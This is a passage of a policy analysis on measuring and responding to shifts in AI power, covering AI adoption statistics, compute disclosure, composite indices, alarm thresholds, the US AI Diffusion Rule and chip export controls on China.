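### Where researchers work and who uses AI

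Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. That attraction may be weakening. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before.

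Such a sudden fall is somewhat suspicious. Analysts often locate researchers through their publications or online profiles, and people who have just moved may not have published or updated anything yet. Even if the fall is real, it is a fall in new arrivals. Most of the researchers who came earlier are still there, and it would take years of low arrivals to change where most of the expertise is.

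Countries rank very differently on adoption. According to Stanford HAI, 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore use generative AI, while the United States ranks 24th at 28.3%. If Ding is right that the countries that gain most from a general technology are those that spread it through their economies, this low adoption is a warning sign for the United States, even though it leads on nearly every count of chips.

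Adoption figures depend heavily on who answers the survey and what counts as use. Stanford HAI puts adoption by organisations at 88%, whereas the Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms were using AI around the start of 2026. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has automated its accounts can both answer yes. Revenue is a better sign of heavy use, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates the use of open-weight models, because anyone can run them without paying the developer.

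### What the counts miss and what disclosure could fix

Companies could fill some of the gaps immediately. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI developers already track how much computing power goes into new models and should have to publish it. This would replace estimates of training compute with actual figures and supply much of the missing data for the newest models.

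Rented compute would be nearly as easy to count, since cloud companies know whom they bill. They could report how many H100-equivalents they rent to customers from each country without naming anyone. This reporting would also help with domestic questions, such as how much AI compute goes to the leading labs. Epoch AI thinks most of it probably goes elsewhere, but it has to infer this from outside. It would still be hard to tell which country a customer is from if it rents through a shell company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of owners with possible Chinese ties behind Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

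Unreleased models are harder to measure. A lab may use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it, and if American labs wait longer than Chinese ones, release dates understate how far Chinese labs lag behind. Labs are unlikely to publish details of their best unreleased work, but they could give test results to a government agency in confidence. The agency would then have to use them promptly. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

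Efficiency gains would remain difficult to measure even if all chip numbers were disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the connections between chips, which affect how quickly a model runs. Efficiency also depends on software and training data. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its training data was better chosen. A country with a tenth of the chips could therefore be less far behind than its share suggests. Publishing a measure of work done, such as the number of tokens processed each month, would capture some of these gains, although it would not show whether the work was useful.

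Smugglers don't disclose their shipments, so investigators have to rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from the Chinese resale market. Together they suggest that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies' recorded 5% share is roughly a million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate would raise that share to about 8%, and the full range would put it between about 6% and 13%. Even 13% would leave China far behind, but the range is wider than the recorded share itself.

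Trade records can also point to chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Countries sometimes classify the same shipment differently, so a mismatch is grounds for an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses a more direct approach, in which regulators use technical methods to check where a chip physically is. This could reveal that a chip registered in Malaysia is in Shenzhen, but it would not reveal who is renting the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

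Any American disclosure law would also reveal nothing new about China's own data centres. That is a serious problem for anyone comparing the two countries, but not for a regulator checking whether American start-ups can find another supplier, because the law could require American cloud companies to hand over their contracts, waiting lists and prices.

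## Turning indicators into a decision: indices, thresholds and triggers

A regulator that had those contracts, waiting lists and prices would still have to decide when they show a problem. The usual approach is to combine several indicators into a single score, called a composite index, and to set in advance the threshold at which someone must respond. Both the score and the threshold depend on judgements that can reverse the result.

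### How to build an index

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Suppose a ministry follows its ten steps to build an index of national AI power.

The first step is to define power and its parts, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The second is to choose indicators that fit the definition, even if other figures are easier to get. The handbook warns that index makers too often mix inputs, such as chips, with outputs, such as the work that firms do with them. If the ministry wants to know what countries achieve with AI, the number of chips doesn't belong in the index.

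In step three, the ministry either leaves out countries with missing data or estimates their figures. Most estimation methods assume that a missing figure is no higher or lower than those of otherwise similar countries. This assumption fails if a government conceals its military data centres because they are unusually large, and no statistical test can detect the failure.

Step four is to check which indicators move together. An index that includes both chips and the electricity used by data centres may count nearly the same thing twice. But correlation alone doesn't prove that an indicator is redundant. In an index of online business that the handbook discusses, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may describe different stages of adoption.

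Step five puts all the indicators on a common scale. A popular formula, called min-max, gives the highest country 100 and the lowest zero:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

One very large value pushes all the other scores close together. If the lowest share is close to zero, the shares of delivered compute given earlier (72% for the United States and about 10% for China) give the United States a score of 100 and China a score of 14, while a country with 2% scores less than 3. A country's score can also fall because the leader has grown, even if nothing has changed in that country.

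Step six is to choose the weights and the formula for combining the scores. Suppose the index has only two indicators, compute and adoption (how widely a country's organisations use AI). Country A scores 80 on compute and 40 on adoption. Country B scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If adoption has a weight of 60%, the totals are

A: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56

B: 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58

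and B leads. The order changes when adoption's weight passes 4/7, or about 57%. Someone who thinks that chips will decide the next war and someone who agrees with Ding that power comes from spreading a technology widely will therefore rank the same two countries differently. The handbook describes weights as essentially value judgements, whatever method produces them. Equal weights are a judgement too. If the ministry used three indicators of compute and one of adoption, equal weights would make compute 75% of the score.

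A weighted average also lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. A country C with 100 for compute and 10 for adoption would get 55 at equal weights, the same as B. A geometric average, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives B about 53 and C about 32. The geometric average seems more accurate if chips are of little value to a country whose firms and armed forces don't know how to use them.

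In the remaining steps, the ministry varies its choices to see how far the ranking depends on them (step seven), traces the scores back to the indicators that drive them (step eight), compares the index with other measures (step nine) and decides how to display it (step ten). Step seven matters most for A and B. The ministry should report that A leads if adoption counts for less than 57% of the index, not simply that A leads.

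Some statisticians would publish the indicators side by side instead of combining them, because they consider the weights arbitrary. Supporters of composite indices reply that a single figure attracts media attention and so reaches policymakers. The OECD, which publishes composites itself, acknowledges that users often misinterpret them because they can't see how the figures were produced.

Separate indicators are safer than a composite index for triggering a response, because a composite can stay flat while something important changes. For example, if control over chips became more concentrated while models became cheaper, the two changes could cancel out in an index of market power, even though anyone who rents chips would have become more dependent on the chips' owners. A composite may still be worth using to start a public debate, despite its flaws.

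### Stanford's ranking of countries

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool follows this general method. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition that covers 36 countries and groups 42 indicators into eight pillars, which range from research, infrastructure and the economy to education, public opinion, diversity, government policy and responsible AI. The tool applies the min-max formula to each indicator, averages the results within each pillar and then averages the pillars. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

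Four senior members of the team proposed weights separately, and the tool uses the median of their answers. Users can change any weight with a slider, which is a strength because they can see whether different weights would change a ranking.

The default weights are hard to interpret, however. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. A low weight can mean either that something matters little or that it is poorly measured. One of the education indicators counts AI degree programmes taught in English, which is a poor guide to how many engineers China trains. The team also considered the share of businesses that use AI, a measure similar to the adoption figure that decided the contest between A and B, but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries.

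Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) has a misleading title because the rankings measure AI vibrancy, which Fattorini and colleagues define as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. Publications, investment and social media posts about AI all raise a country's score, but none of them shows that it can get another country to do anything.

A country's rank can also change because the index itself was revised. The next edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* (2025) reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. But in the earlier edition, Stanford HAI had ranked the United Kingdom third and India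 fourth for 2023, so the United Kingdom either rose one place or fell two, depending on which edition supplies the 2023 rank. The revised indicators are the most likely explanation for the discrepancy. Anyone who ties a trigger to an index should keep the formula fixed, or at least recalculate earlier years whenever it changes and never compare scores from different editions.

### An index of relations

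Kim and colleagues propose an AI Power Disparity Index that uses pairs of actors, instead of countries, as its unit. For each pair, it would record Dahl's four dimensions of power (bases, means, scope and degree) and the cost to each side. The result would be an ordered list of values (a vector), because Kim and colleagues consider it futile to seek one number for an actor's total power over everyone else.

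They propose four groups of actors as a minimum:

- Academia trains AI researchers and influences scientific priorities.
- Civil society, which includes the general public, supplies data and can audit AI systems or sue over them.
- The technology sector builds the models, funds research and lobbies governments.
- Governments regulate AI, buy it and set standards.

Each of the four groups can have power over the other three, so there are 12 relations and, with six dimensions each, 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into ten actors, an option Kim and colleagues mention, would produce 156 relations and 936 entries. Some division is necessary, because an index that treated all governments or the whole technology sector as a single actor could not show relations within those groups, such as the one between the United States and China or a start-up's dependence on a chip maker.

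The university example shows the advantage of a vector. A new public research facility left the cloud company with all its chips but cut the degree of its power from 0.6 to almost zero, so the company could no longer get the lab to do what it wanted. If someone had scored all six dimensions from 0 to 100 and averaged them, this change alone would have lowered the average by only 10 points. A vector would show the full fall in degree.

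Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The organisers first ask open questions about what the index should capture. They then ask which indicators suit each relation, where the data could come from and what to do about gaps. After each round, the experts see how much support each idea received and can revise their answers. The process ends when the answers stop changing.

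Anonymity helps because a campaigner might otherwise defer to a famous engineer from a large company. But it doesn't stop the engineer from playing down the company's power. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if the experts share a mistaken belief. Recruitment therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with the organisers' contacts, asking them for more names, and then recruiting from whichever groups are under-represented.

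The finished index would contain a power profile for each actor, a set of scores for each relation and a written report on details that the numbers leave out. The paper designs the index but does not fill it with data. Kim and colleagues conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, but they infer this from cheaper hardware, growing private investment and more capable models, which are all changes in the bases of power. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the kind of evidence that the index should improve on.

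### Four actors and five kinds of power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a broader map with 20 combinations of actor and power. The four actors are People, the State, Enterprises and AI, and each can hold economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative or physical power. For example, People have economic power through their work and spending, the State through taxes and regulation, and Enterprises through capital and prices. AI systems could gain economic power by allocating resources or making purchases on their own. A second chart lists ways for each actor to check the others. People can strike against an enterprise or take it to court, and the State can ban an AI system or require a way to switch it off.

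| | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | AI Power Disparity Index | Four-actor map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI activity in each country | One actor's power over another | Which actors hold which kinds of power |
| Actors | 36 countries (2024 edition) | Academia, civil society, technology sector, governments | People, State, Enterprises, AI |
| Result | A score and a rank | Six dimensions for each relation | A grid of examples |
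| Data | Yes | None yet | None yet |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose triggers to go with the map. They warn that policymakers may mistake a temporary surge of power for a structural change and, without agreed methods, will intervene too early or too late. Their quantitative triggers include market concentration above a set level, a gap in epistemic power above a set size, and a spike in volatility (how suddenly a balance of power could break down). Their qualitative triggers include the systematic failure of checks between actors and a collapse of legitimacy. They also want affected people to be able to raise the alarm themselves.

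Market concentration is the only quantitative trigger with an established unit. Nobody has a scale for epistemic power, and the paper sets no levels for any of its triggers. The qualitative triggers may be easier to put into practice than they look. For example, "checks are failing" could become a statement that an auditor could verify, such as "complaints about the agency's AI system have doubled in three years, but no appeal has succeeded".

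Counting AI as an actor is the most disputable part of the map. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare AI systems to corporations, which the law came to treat as actors because people had to negotiate with them and hold them responsible. A market doesn't count as an actor, because it makes no identifiable decisions of its own. They say their argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or having rights.

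The choice between this approach and that of Kim and colleagues, who assign the power to the organisations behind the systems, determines whose power appears to have changed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a British welfare system that flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud and gave claimants no meaningful way to object. On their map, part of the welfare department's power over claimants would now belong to AI. But such software lets a department investigate more people with fewer staff, so its own power over them has probably grown. An index that assigned this power to the software could show the State getting weaker just as claimants found it harder to resist. The department also paused parts of the system after public criticism, which suggests it was still in charge.

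An index would be more informative if it recorded how long each organisation could keep working without its AI, instead of giving AI its own entry.

### When to act on an alarm

Whatever the indicator, a government can make two kinds of mistake. It can respond to a power shift that isn't real (a false alarm) or fail to respond to one that is (a miss). Let p be the probability that the shift is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better if

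pM > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 relations between AI suppliers and their customers and expects a real shift in 5% of them. Its indicator raises an alarm for 80% of real shifts, but also for 10% of the relations in which nothing lasting has happened. It therefore detects 40 of the 50 real shifts and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 relations. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

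If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. An alarm that puts the probability at 30% is well above that threshold. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the agency should not act on the alarm alone. Responding to every alarm would then be worse than having no indicator, because it would lead to 105 mistakes (95 false alarms and 10 misses), whereas never responding would lead to only 50 misses.

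The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate of 5%. If the starting estimate is 1%, the probability after an alarm is about 7%, and even an agency that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should wait. If it is 10%, the probability after an alarm is 47%. People who disagree about how common power shifts are can therefore disagree about whether to act, even if they accept the same indicator and agree on how bad each type of error is.

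M also has to be the harm that acting would prevent, not the total harm from the shift. Suppose the total harm is nine times the harm from a false alarm, but the planned response would prevent only a quarter of it. The ratio is 1 to 2.25, so the standard rises to about 31%, and the same alarm no longer quite meets it. A government whose tools are weak should either find better ones or require stronger evidence before acting.

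The hardest numbers to obtain are the rates of detection and false alarms. An agency that watches hundreds of suppliers can learn them from experience and test an indicator on past cases before relying on it. There are no past cases for an event that has never happened, such as the extreme concentration of power discussed earlier. The formula is still useful for such events, because using it requires people who want to act or wait to state how harmful they think each mistake would be.

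### Leaving enough time

The trigger in the university example was one provider supplying 60% of academic computing for two years in a row. If the indicator's errors are independent from year to year, a second alarm raises the probability of a real shift from 30% to 77%, but requiring two alarms lowers the chance of detecting a real shift from 80% to 64%. The errors may not be independent, since a chip shortage that lasted two years could cause both alarms.

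The labs may also be unable to wait that long. Suppose the figures come out nine months after the end of the second year, officials spend six months on a review, and a public computing centre takes two years to build. The labs would get help more than five years after the provider's share first passed 60%.

International indices can be slow too. The 2025 edition of the Vibrancy Tool covers 2024, and Stanford HAI planned the next update for the end of 2026. For most of 2026, the tool's newest scores therefore covered a period before the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the Chinese models in the latest government tests.

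One solution is to work backwards from the harm:

trigger level = harmful level − (yearly rise × years needed to respond)

If labs can no longer refuse the provider's demands once the share reaches 75%, and a response takes three years, the trigger should be 60% if the share rises by 5 points a year and 45% if it rises by 10. Many alarms at 45% will be false, so faster change makes it harder to choose between risking false alarms and risking a late response. Preparing the response in advance reduces both risks. If the government had already chosen a site and a supplier for the computing centre and could build it in one year, it could set the trigger at 65% even with the faster rise.

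### Gaming the indicators

Once a threshold has consequences, the people it affects will try to avoid crossing it. The cloud company could bring its recorded share of academic computing below 60% by selling some of that computing through a reseller, but the labs would be just as dependent on it as before. Numerical thresholds in AI and platform laws create the same incentive.

Those who build an index can manipulate it. The OECD handbook warns that people may misuse a composite index to support a policy they already want. A ministry that wants money for data centres could give compute a high weight so that the country appears to be falling behind. Before an election, the same government might prefer weights that put the country near the top.

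Rules for missing data can reward secrecy. The Vibrancy Tool replaces a missing value with the median of all countries. It gets much of its data from outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, so governments have little opportunity to gain by withholding data. But suppose a regulator scored AI suppliers on how easily customers can leave, relied on the suppliers' own answers and filled gaps with the median. Every supplier that expected a below-average score would score higher by not answering. Filling gaps with the worst plausible value would remove the incentive to withhold answers.

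Sometimes it is good for people to try to improve their score. Kim and colleagues report that AI developers became more transparent on average after researchers began to score them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer that publishes more information to get a better score has done what the researchers hoped. Gaming is harmful when someone can improve the indicator without changing the relation it is meant to measure.

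The best defence is probably to use several indicators that are hard to fake simultaneously. A reseller might hide the cloud company's share from the official figures, but the regulator could ask a random sample of labs to get quotes from other suppliers. If the labs can't find spare capacity, a recorded share of 55% should not reassure anyone. Random checks also let a regulator publish its rules without telling companies exactly what it will examine.

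### Who should hold the data

Everyone who could hold the data has some interest in the results. Kim and colleagues would give the job to experts from all four of their groups, ideally within an established project such as Stanford's AI Index. Such a project has a good reputation and is independent of government. But universities are one of the groups the index would measure, and Kim and colleagues list research funding among the ways technology companies gain power over universities. A university project also can't force a company to hand over its contracts.

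A government agency can, but records detailed enough to show which customers depend on a cloud company would also show a president which company to threaten in order to shut down an opposition newspaper's website. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest independent oversight bodies with the power to subpoena evidence, which is a better option provided the government can't dismiss their members at will.

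Separating data collection from decisions about how to respond would also help. A statistical office could keep the raw records confidential and publish totals, while a regulator decides how to respond to them. The office would have no policy to defend, and the regulator couldn't quietly adjust the figures. If the indicator concerns the government's own power, such as the number of officials whose refusal could stop an order, the people who collect it should report to parliament or the courts. In every case, the office should publish the formula and enough data for outsiders to redo the calculation with other weights.

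### Automatic responses and reviews

A trigger can either start a response automatically or only require someone to investigate. An investigation does much less harm than a wrong response, so it can start on weaker evidence. It also tests the alarm a second time. Suppose the agency with 135 alarms reviews them all, and its reviewers confirm 90% of the real shifts and mistakenly confirm 10% of the others. They would confirm 36 real shifts and about 10 false ones, so a confirmed alarm has a 79% chance of being real. That justifies acting even if false alarms are as harmful as misses. However, the agency misses four more real shifts and has to conduct 135 reviews.

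The calculation assumes honest reviewers, but a company powerful enough to trigger a review may also be powerful enough to influence the reviewers. It can flood them with documents, lobby the minister or wait for the next election. A review therefore needs a deadline, a duty to publish its reasons and a measure that takes effect if the deadline passes without a decision. A presumption that companies can try to rebut, as in US merger policy, is a useful middle way.

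Automatic responses work best when they do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a supplier's market share passes a threshold, requiring it to report every three months instead of once a year does little damage even if the alarm is false. Cutting a rival state off from chips could do a great deal of damage, and the rival might retaliate before anyone noticed an error in the data. People should check the evidence before taking measures like that.

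An automatic trigger is most justified when the person who would otherwise have to act is the person whose power it limits. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend sunset clauses for AI systems that governments introduce in an emergency, which end the authority to use them on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A date requires no index and is hard to game. The clause also means that a president who wants to keep a surveillance system must persuade parliament to renew it, whereas without the clause parliament would have to find the votes to stop it.

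## Strategy-oriented responses: export controls, deterrence and national AI capacity

A trigger determines when officials act, but what they do depends on what they want to protect. Under a strategy-oriented framework, they want to protect their country's position relative to its rivals. The United States has tried to do this mainly by limiting who can get advanced chips. Other proposals would have states deter each other with threats of sabotage, build their own AI capacity, or worry less about a rival's progress.

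### The logic of relative position

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. In five years, they would have 300 and 100 under one policy, or 200 and 20 under another. The first policy leaves both countries with more, but it shrinks the American lead from 5:1 to 3:1, while the second raises it to 10:1. A government that mainly wants cheap AI for its hospitals and firms would choose the first, but one that fears a war might accept a third less compute to get the second.

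People who agree that their country should win the AI race may still disagree about whether to guard its AI systems or sell them, because they mean different things by winning. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, distinguishes military victory, economic victory and a larger sphere of influence. A government that expects AI to decide a war should guard its best systems. One that expects AI to be more like oil should sell as much as it can, and one that wants allies should attach conditions to its sales. A Carnegie Endowment article from late 2024 calls similar approaches control, diffusion and leverage. It found that supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs, which would make even a short delay to a rival valuable. Supporters of diffusion tend to expect AI to spread over decades, in which case lost customers matter more.

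Two rivals can't both be ahead, so each one's success gives the other a reason to try harder. A simplified version of the arms-race model that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1930s shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of two states builds g units of computing power a year for its own purposes, plus a fraction k of whatever the other builds. Each then ends up building

g / (1 − k)

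Suppose two rival states each build 10 units of AI capacity a year, plus a fraction k of what the other builds. If k is 0.5, each builds 20 units a year. If k is 0.9, each builds 100, although neither is any further ahead. Once k reaches 1, both keep building more each year until they run short of money, chips or electricity. A policy that slows a rival can therefore backfire if it also alarms the rival enough to raise k.

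### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to write a preferred distribution of compute into law. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, points out that earlier controls had mainly covered China and a small group of other countries. The new rule divided the world into three tiers.

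| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of chip licences | Basic cap per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the UK | Presumed approval, with an exemption for many sales | None |
| 2 | Most other countries, such as India, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | Presumed approval up to the cap, then denial | About 50,000 advanced chips |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumed denial | Not applicable |

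The legal text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, sets the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. The cap was therefore

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

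which agrees with the 50,000 chips in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Most buyers outside the third tier could also get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

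Trusted companies could have far more. A "national validated end user" could hold the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by 2027 without using up any of that country's cap. Companies based in the first tier could apply for a universal version, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the third tier if they kept to these limits:

- No more than 25% of a company's AI computing power could be outside the first tier.
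- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside the first tier.
- American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance.

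According to the Carnegie article, the location of data centres seemed important because a host government could steal model weights. It could even seize a data centre if it thought a breakthrough was close, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

The rule had an indicator (licensed TPP), a trigger (the cap) and a response (denying further licences). But the cap did not depend on a country's size, so India had the same basic allowance as Luxembourg. It also did not distinguish between friendly and hostile governments within a tier. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian think tank MP-IDSA, notes that Singapore was in the same tier as Yemen.

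On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the decision followed complaints from the tech industry and other countries. The Commerce Department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to maintain American dominance in AI. Both administrations therefore wanted the United States to lead but disagreed about whether caps would help.

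Opponents feared that countries facing a cap would turn to China, and there was some evidence for this. According to the Carnegie article, Saudi Arabia, which already faced restrictions on buying American chips, was expanding its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested $400 million in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. But China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself at the time, so it probably couldn't have replaced American suppliers quickly. The government dropped the rule before it became clear whether capped countries would turn to China.

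The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the original rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, although the government had put separate controls on Anthropic's models that June. The caps had been law for 22 months but were not enforced once the officials responsible for them disagreed with them, so anyone designing a trigger should consider who could ignore it.

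### Chip controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it imposed the controls because foreign military and intelligence services would use AI for planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance.

The first limits were easy to get around because they covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS changed the thresholds in 2023 to stop such sales.

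The Trump administration later loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported to China. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and BIS names Nvidia's H200 as an example. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to a 25% tariff and to Trump's offer to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s if the US government got 25% of the revenue. This makes it harder to say what the controls measure, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer for China to have.

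Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, like the Beijing company in the earlier example that used 50,000 H100s in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which treats remote access more like a physical shipment.

Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Malaysian data centre would exceed that threshold about 66 times over. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going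 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of twenty data centres. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so the developer would have to keep them separate. It could still use all 14,000 chips to answer users' questions, but could not combine them for one large training run. The rule is weaker against a developer that rents through a shell company, because it applies only if the exporter knows who the customer is.

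### What the chip controls have achieved

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but export controls account for only part of that gap, because American companies have also invested far more. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth as much compute as American ones in the absence of controls, China would have about 14 units for every 72 in the United States, instead of 10, and the controls would explain only a small part of the gap. Nobody knows the true figure, and it could be much higher than a fifth.

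Delays at Chinese labs are more direct evidence, but they have several possible causes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, so Beijing's policy was partly responsible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports only a forecast. Its unnamed sources say that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

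The gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly widened. According to the British estimate given earlier, open models caught up slightly after the start of 2025, while controls were in force. This suggests that a large advantage in chips produces a much smaller advantage in models, perhaps because followers can copy methods and train on the leaders' outputs. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese labs might have caught up completely without them.

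Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that it has brought the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s into China. Enforcement has been slow even in prominent cases. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer mentioned earlier, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only after a scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during the scandal but returned within two weeks, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). He then told a Senate hearing that the company had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). If the reports of the pause are right, a company that the controls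 were supposed to bind had enough influence to delay their enforcement.

The long-term effect of export controls depends mostly on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of United States compute to the compute Chinese firms could use in 2030 under two American policies.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
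| Looser: Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter: strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Critics, including Huang, argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. If they are entirely right, China's production would grow quickly under tighter controls and slowly under looser ones. The American lead in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy, and tighter controls would have cost the United States years of sales. Tighter controls would still produce a larger lead in the meantime, at twelve to one in 2027 rather than seven to one. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in 2027 or 2028 might consider that worth the lost sales.

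The assumption is probably too strong. China's government already discourages the use of American chips, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep doing so regardless of US policy. Tighter controls may speed up a programme that China would have pursued anyway, but they are unlikely to account for all of its growth.

China can also respond with controls of its own. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, it has 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of rare earths. It briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute with the United States. Such retaliation raises k in the arms-race model.

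Anthropic and other supporters of tight export controls make a good case that the United States can risk slowing down to make its AI safer only if China slows down too. A larger lead would give American companies more time for testing, but competition among themselves gives them a strong reason not to use it that way. A lead over China would therefore improve safety much more if something also limited that competition.

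### Deterrence through sabotage

Chip export controls are meant to keep rivals behind, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, starts from the worry that other states would not tolerate a decisive lead. A state that built superintelligence might be able to dominate all others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and its data centres would be easy to damage.

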